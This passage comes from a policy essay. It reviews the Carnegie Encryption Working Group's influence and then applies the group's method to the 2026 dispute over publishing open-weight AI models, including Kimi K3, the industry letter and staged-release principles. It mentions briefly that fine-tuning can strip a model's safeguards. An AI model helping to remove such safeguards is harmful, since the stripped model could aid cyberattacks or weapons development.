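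Graham's bill is the best evidence that the report had little effect on the legislators it was written for. He had presided over a hearing at which a leading prosecutor cited the report and offered not to seek access to messages. Six months later, Graham's bill sought access to both messages and devices. Barr praised it. LegiScan's *Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act* (2020) records that the bill died in committee, but that is weak evidence that the report had any influence. Most bills die in committee, and Pfefferkorn noted that earlier drafts on device access, from Vance and Feinstein in 2016, had failed before the group existed.

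### How much access police already had

The group's first principle is that a scheme should address a problem that police have shown to exist. Vance had better figures than most. His office received about 1,600 mobile devices a year, almost half of them made by Apple, and more than 82 per cent of the Apple devices arrived locked. Over half of the devices received in 2019 came from violent crime investigations. The group had asked agencies for counts of this kind, but Vance's office had already been publishing annual reports since 2015.

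He also testified that his office had paid private companies hundreds of thousands of dollars for hacking tools, that the tools failed in roughly half of cases, and that only a handful of local agencies could afford them. The last claim is hard to accept. In October 2020, Harlan Yu's organisation, Upturn, published a study using public records to show that at least 2,000 American police agencies, across all fifty states, had bought tools for extracting data from phones. Police used them to investigate shoplifting and graffiti as well as murder.

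Buying a tool does not guarantee that it will open a phone, so Upturn's count does not refute Vance's failure rate. It does change the picture of the status quo, against which the group wanted people to judge any new scheme. Many police forces could already open some phones, often with few rules about when they should, which makes the principle of limitation look more urgent than it did in the report. Pfefferkorn concluded from Vance's complaint about cost that if small agencies cannot afford the tools, Congress could give them more money without touching encryption. She cited a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which police ranked the difficulty of finding out which company held the data, and then getting it, well above that of opening devices.

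### Members in office

Three of the speakers announced for *Out of the Political Trenches*, a Carnegie Endowment online event in May 2020, held senior government posts little more than a year later. Haines became director of national intelligence on 21 January 2021, McDonough secretary of veterans affairs, and Inglis the first national cyber director. Monaco, another member of the working group, became deputy attorney general.

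Most of the government jobs that members of the group took gave them little influence over encryption policy. Haines oversaw foreign intelligence, which the group had excluded at the first step of its work, and McDonough ran veterans' hospitals and benefits. Waldron and Lesmes hoped that Inglis, the new cyber director, would bring some order to encryption policy, but the FBI answered to the Justice Department, not to him. Monaco had the most relevant post because she helped run that department.

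Congress passed no law on access to phones while they were in office. This doesn't show that the report failed or succeeded. The working group had recommended further discussion and no legislation, so lawmakers could have been following its advice or could never have read the report.

### Britain, Europe and the United States after 2021

Britain's dispute with Apple fell outside the question the group studied. In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups protected by an optional form of end-to-end encryption. Apple withdrew the option from British users the next month. American officials objected to the order's scope, and in August 2025 they announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Reports that autumn described a new order that covered only British users.

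Read in full, the report does not favour the order, though a loose reading might suggest it does because backups are data at rest. Police can read a backup without having anyone's phone, and a company that could decrypt one protected backup remotely could probably decrypt many. The order also shows that the third branch is dated. The group treated the cloud as the lesser problem largely because providers held the keys, but under the option Apple introduced in 2022, the provider no longer does.

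The European Union came closer to the Carnegie group's approach. In 2023 it set up a group of experts and officials to examine police access to data. They divided their work into data on a user's device, data in a provider's systems, and data in transit, categories that match the Carnegie group's second and third branches almost exactly. But the Europeans sought better access in all three areas, while the Carnegie group had used its divisions to decide what to leave alone. The European Commission's 2025 plan for lawful access likewise covers both intercepting communications and examining seized devices. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since engineers and prosecutors had long used the same categories.

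The American government also moved towards the group's view of messages, but for a separate reason. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into several American telephone companies and had reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December the federal cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI continued to favour what it calls "responsibly managed" encryption, which a company can undo when a court orders it to.

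## Whether the method suits the dispute over open-weight AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it in private and retrain it for other purposes. Governments, companies and researchers disagree over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. As in the encryption dispute, both sides say they are protecting security, and both have evidence for that claim.

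### What publishing the weights changes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers worldwide. Neither the company nor the government could have turned off a model that people had already downloaded.

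People who worry about open weights regard the off switch as a safeguard, but supporters of open weights can take the same episode as a reason to own a copy that no government can disable. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the treatment of Fable 5 made it reasonable to fear government limits on open models.

Critics of open-weight models worry that they are too easy to change. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss this. Licence terms offer little protection, since people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. The critics' main fears are that published models will help people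 break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Supporters of open release fear that, without it, a few companies will control a technology everyone depends on, and defenders will lack tools as good as the attackers'.

### The meeting at Bellagio

The Carnegie Endowment has already tried to find common ground in this dispute. In late April 2024 it gathered experts for several days of structured discussion at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* by Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), came out that July. Its 18 authors included academics, people from civil society, and employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for publishing open models. In this respect the Bellagio group improved on the Encryption Working Group, which had no member listed as working for Apple or Google.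 But no author worked for a Chinese developer, and none was a serving government official.

The paper's text does not mention the Encryption Working Group. Carnegie hosted both efforts, but that does not show that one grew out of the other, and they proceeded quite differently. The 2019 group narrowed its subject to one kind of scheme. The Bellagio participants kept the whole subject, chose no test case, and looked for statements that all of them could sign. They ended with seven points of emerging consensus and seventeen open questions.

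They mainly argued that open and closed models both have a legitimate place, though a few models, mostly future ones, might be too risky to publish straight away. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly should have withheld. They recommended basing release decisions on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. For example, a model that repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk. For the riskiest models they favoured "precautionary friction", such as staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a few users and then gradually widens it.

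The other points were that openness comes in degrees, that publishing weights tends to magnify both good and bad effects, that release decisions involve value judgements which developers should explain, and that open models differ from open-source software.

Agreement came more easily because few of these points settle what to do with a particular model. The participants wrote that the real debate was about how to draw practical lines in specific cases, but they did not draw any. They left open several questions about how to do so, such as which tests to run, what form a risk threshold should take and who should decide. The 2019 group did not agree on a scheme either, but it left a checklist for evaluating a design.

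### Testing the consensus against July 2026

Bateman and colleagues believed that the camps were converging, but said the common ground might not last. It was tested two years later, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot published the full weights ten days later, the Chinese site Huxiu reported in *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). Between the unveiling and the release of the weights, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

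American industry replied with a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open models lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier and let many people find and fix flaws. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but thought prohibition was the wrong response because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

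Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published a response from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

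Both texts reject a ban, accept that nobody can recall published weights, and want narrow legal remedies for the improper copying of closed models. That supports the Bellagio finding. However, two of the signers' arguments fit poorly with what the Bellagio participants had written. The signers cited open-source software as proof that openness can bring security, but the Bellagio participants had warned against equating open models with open-source software, partly because nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary code. The signers also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas the Bellagio participants had favoured precaution for the most capable models.

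Google, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the open research group EleutherAI all signed the letter, and each had a current employee or fellow among the Bellagio authors. None of them broke a promise, because the paper stated that its points did not commit anyone's employer. But the consensus did little to constrain organisations once a ban seemed possible.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and more than 35 partners launched on 27 July to build open security tools for AI, is harder to explain as a dispute between two camps. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the founding members. Yet OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open weights, so a company's absence from the main project to make them safer is weak evidence that it opposes them.

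The tone of the argument had not improved much. A Lawfare commentary complained that the fight had returned to absolute positions, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described "bad blood" between the companies. The Bellagio participants had predicted that the debate would soon spread beyond experts and might bring polarisation and gridlock.

Neither government has settled its policy since. In August the White House completed guidelines for testing powerful models before release. It asked only makers of closed American models with top hacking ability to submit them voluntarily, and exempted American open models, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). The exemption is odd because a developer can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, as it could a closed one. In September Congress advanced a bill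 to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 2 December a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

China's position has been no clearer. Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping had called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance them. By October, Beijing had proposed new export controls on AI. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the proposal was a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models but was not doing so yet.

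### The 2019 steps applied to one decision

The Encryption Working Group would probably have begun by asking which parts of this dispute to leave out. In his statement, Amodei says his greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models for its own army and police, and he considers it irrelevant whether those models are open. That problem can be set aside, as the group set aside foreign intelligence in 2019, and so can the quarrel over copying.

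The next step is to choose a capability, and cyberattack is a better first choice than biological attack because defenders can use the same model to find and repair their own flaws, and because the White House guidelines already rely on benchmarks of hacking ability. The class of model can be narrow too. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, but hardly any matter here. The relevant ones are general-purpose models that are better at breaking into computers than anything already available to download.

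The last step is to choose one decision within a staged release. Suppose that an American developer has given such a model to a group of vetted defenders. What should it have to show before it publishes the weights? A list of principles for that decision might look like this:

- Marginal risk: testers compare the model with the best tools that attackers can already get, including existing open models.
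- Realistic testing: testers first try to remove the model's safeguards, because attackers will.
- Defensive benefit: defenders get access early enough to fix what the model finds, and report whether they did.
- Equity: the vetted group includes hospitals, schools and small firms as well as large technology companies.
- Time limits: each stage ends on a set date unless new evidence justifies an extension, so that staging does not turn into an undeclared ban.
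- Accountability: the developer publishes its reasons and as much of the evidence as it safely can.

The evaluators would then look for weak points by working through use cases. A criminal gang downloads the model on the day of release and uses it against hospitals. A foreign intelligence service that has a comparable model of its own also downloads it. A vetted researcher's copy leaks during the second stage. A company retrains the model for customer service and weakens its safeguards without noticing. A foreign rival publishes an equivalent model halfway through the process. In each case, they would ask how much more somebody could do than before, and to how many targets. The intelligence service gains little, while the gang may gain a great deal, so a single rating of the model as "dangerous" would hide this difference.

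The leak scenario also helps refine the tiered release that Özcan and colleagues proposed. They would leave most models open. For models above a safety threshold that still have clear scientific value, they suggested letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. For wider and less risky use, they proposed sandboxes, where people can experiment with a model without obtaining its weights. But a leaked medical record harms mainly the patient, while any attacker who finds a copy of a leaked model can use it. So even vetted researchers should probably start in a sandbox and download the weights only at a later stage.

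Marginal risk serves the same purpose here as the 2019 group's comparison with the status quo. Critics cannot blame a model for dangers that already exist, and supporters have to measure what the model adds. But the baseline moves with each release, so a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a large increase in risk that no one approved. Bateman and colleagues acknowledged that choosing a baseline is an unsolved problem. Evaluators could reduce the problem by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, say two years earlier.

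The lack of a pass mark would also remain a problem. Özcan and colleagues looked to government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds. They acknowledged that some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The 2019 group reached its narrow question by finding a case where the damage was limited, because police or a thief would need to hold each phone before opening it. Open weights have no such limit, since one download can be used for any number of attacks and copies cost almost nothing. The closest substitute is the need for computing power, which large models use a lot of. Demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's own capacity within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But an attacker can rent or steal computing power,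 and needs less of it than a company serving millions of customers. So the worked example can make a release decision more careful, but it cannot limit the harm if the decision is wrong.

American law could reach every phone maker that wants to sell in the United States, but it cannot make Moonshot delay a release in China. Özcan and colleagues described an earlier case. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible help to makers of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure those dangers, so the two models may not have been equally risky, but no common rule applied to both developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be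 possible because it is in China's interest too. Rivals have a less obvious reason to cooperate against hacking, since their own intelligence services practise it.

AI capabilities also change faster than committees work. The Encryption Working Group met for more than a year, and phones still worked much the same way when it finished. Özcan and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and the gap has narrowed since. If a rival's open model is four months behind, a six-month staged release provides no protection in its last two months. An expert group could still write lasting principles, but it would have to leave the choice of models and thresholds to a body that can revise them every few months.

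Financial interests make concessions harder in the open-weight dispute. The most prominent members of the 2019 group had left the agencies they once spoke for and had little to lose by accepting an imperfect outcome. NVIDIA, by contrast, sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei had to deny that he wanted to protect his business. Huxiu also reported on a separate letter from 179 American startups, whose organisers found that nearly half of the startup products they surveyed were built directly on Chinese open models. OpenAI signed the July letter, although its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they make it hard to choose a group's members. A group that included company employees might agree on very little,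 but if they were left out, the companies could ignore whatever it agreed on, as the Justice Department ignored the 2019 report.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should concentrate on making society better able to withstand attacks from any source, rather than on whether models are released. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, they wrote, and competitors can match the most advanced models within months. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep adding them, first on open models, then on paid access to closed ones, and perhaps on the movement of researchers.

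Participants in the open-weight dispute have drawn on the history of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. This history is good evidence that governments struggle to contain software, but weaker evidence that containment is unnecessary. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

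Kapoor and Narayanan have a more direct precedent for cyberattacks. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became safer. They admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They want governments to pay for testing and repairs in such places, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials.

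Amodei's statement contains the best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, although he was answering the industry letter. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case, and resilience works only if the defence arrives in time. Kapoor and Narayanan respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act now to make each of these harder to obtain. But they concede that the US government has been slow to do this, which is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on it.

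The two positions are closer on cyberattacks than they appear. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and a short staged release would do much the same. They would object if such a measure became compulsory or open-ended. The two sides disagree more deeply about biology, because a few months' head start is worth much less when the defence takes years. A working group that followed the 2019 example by starting with the easiest part would leave biology for later.
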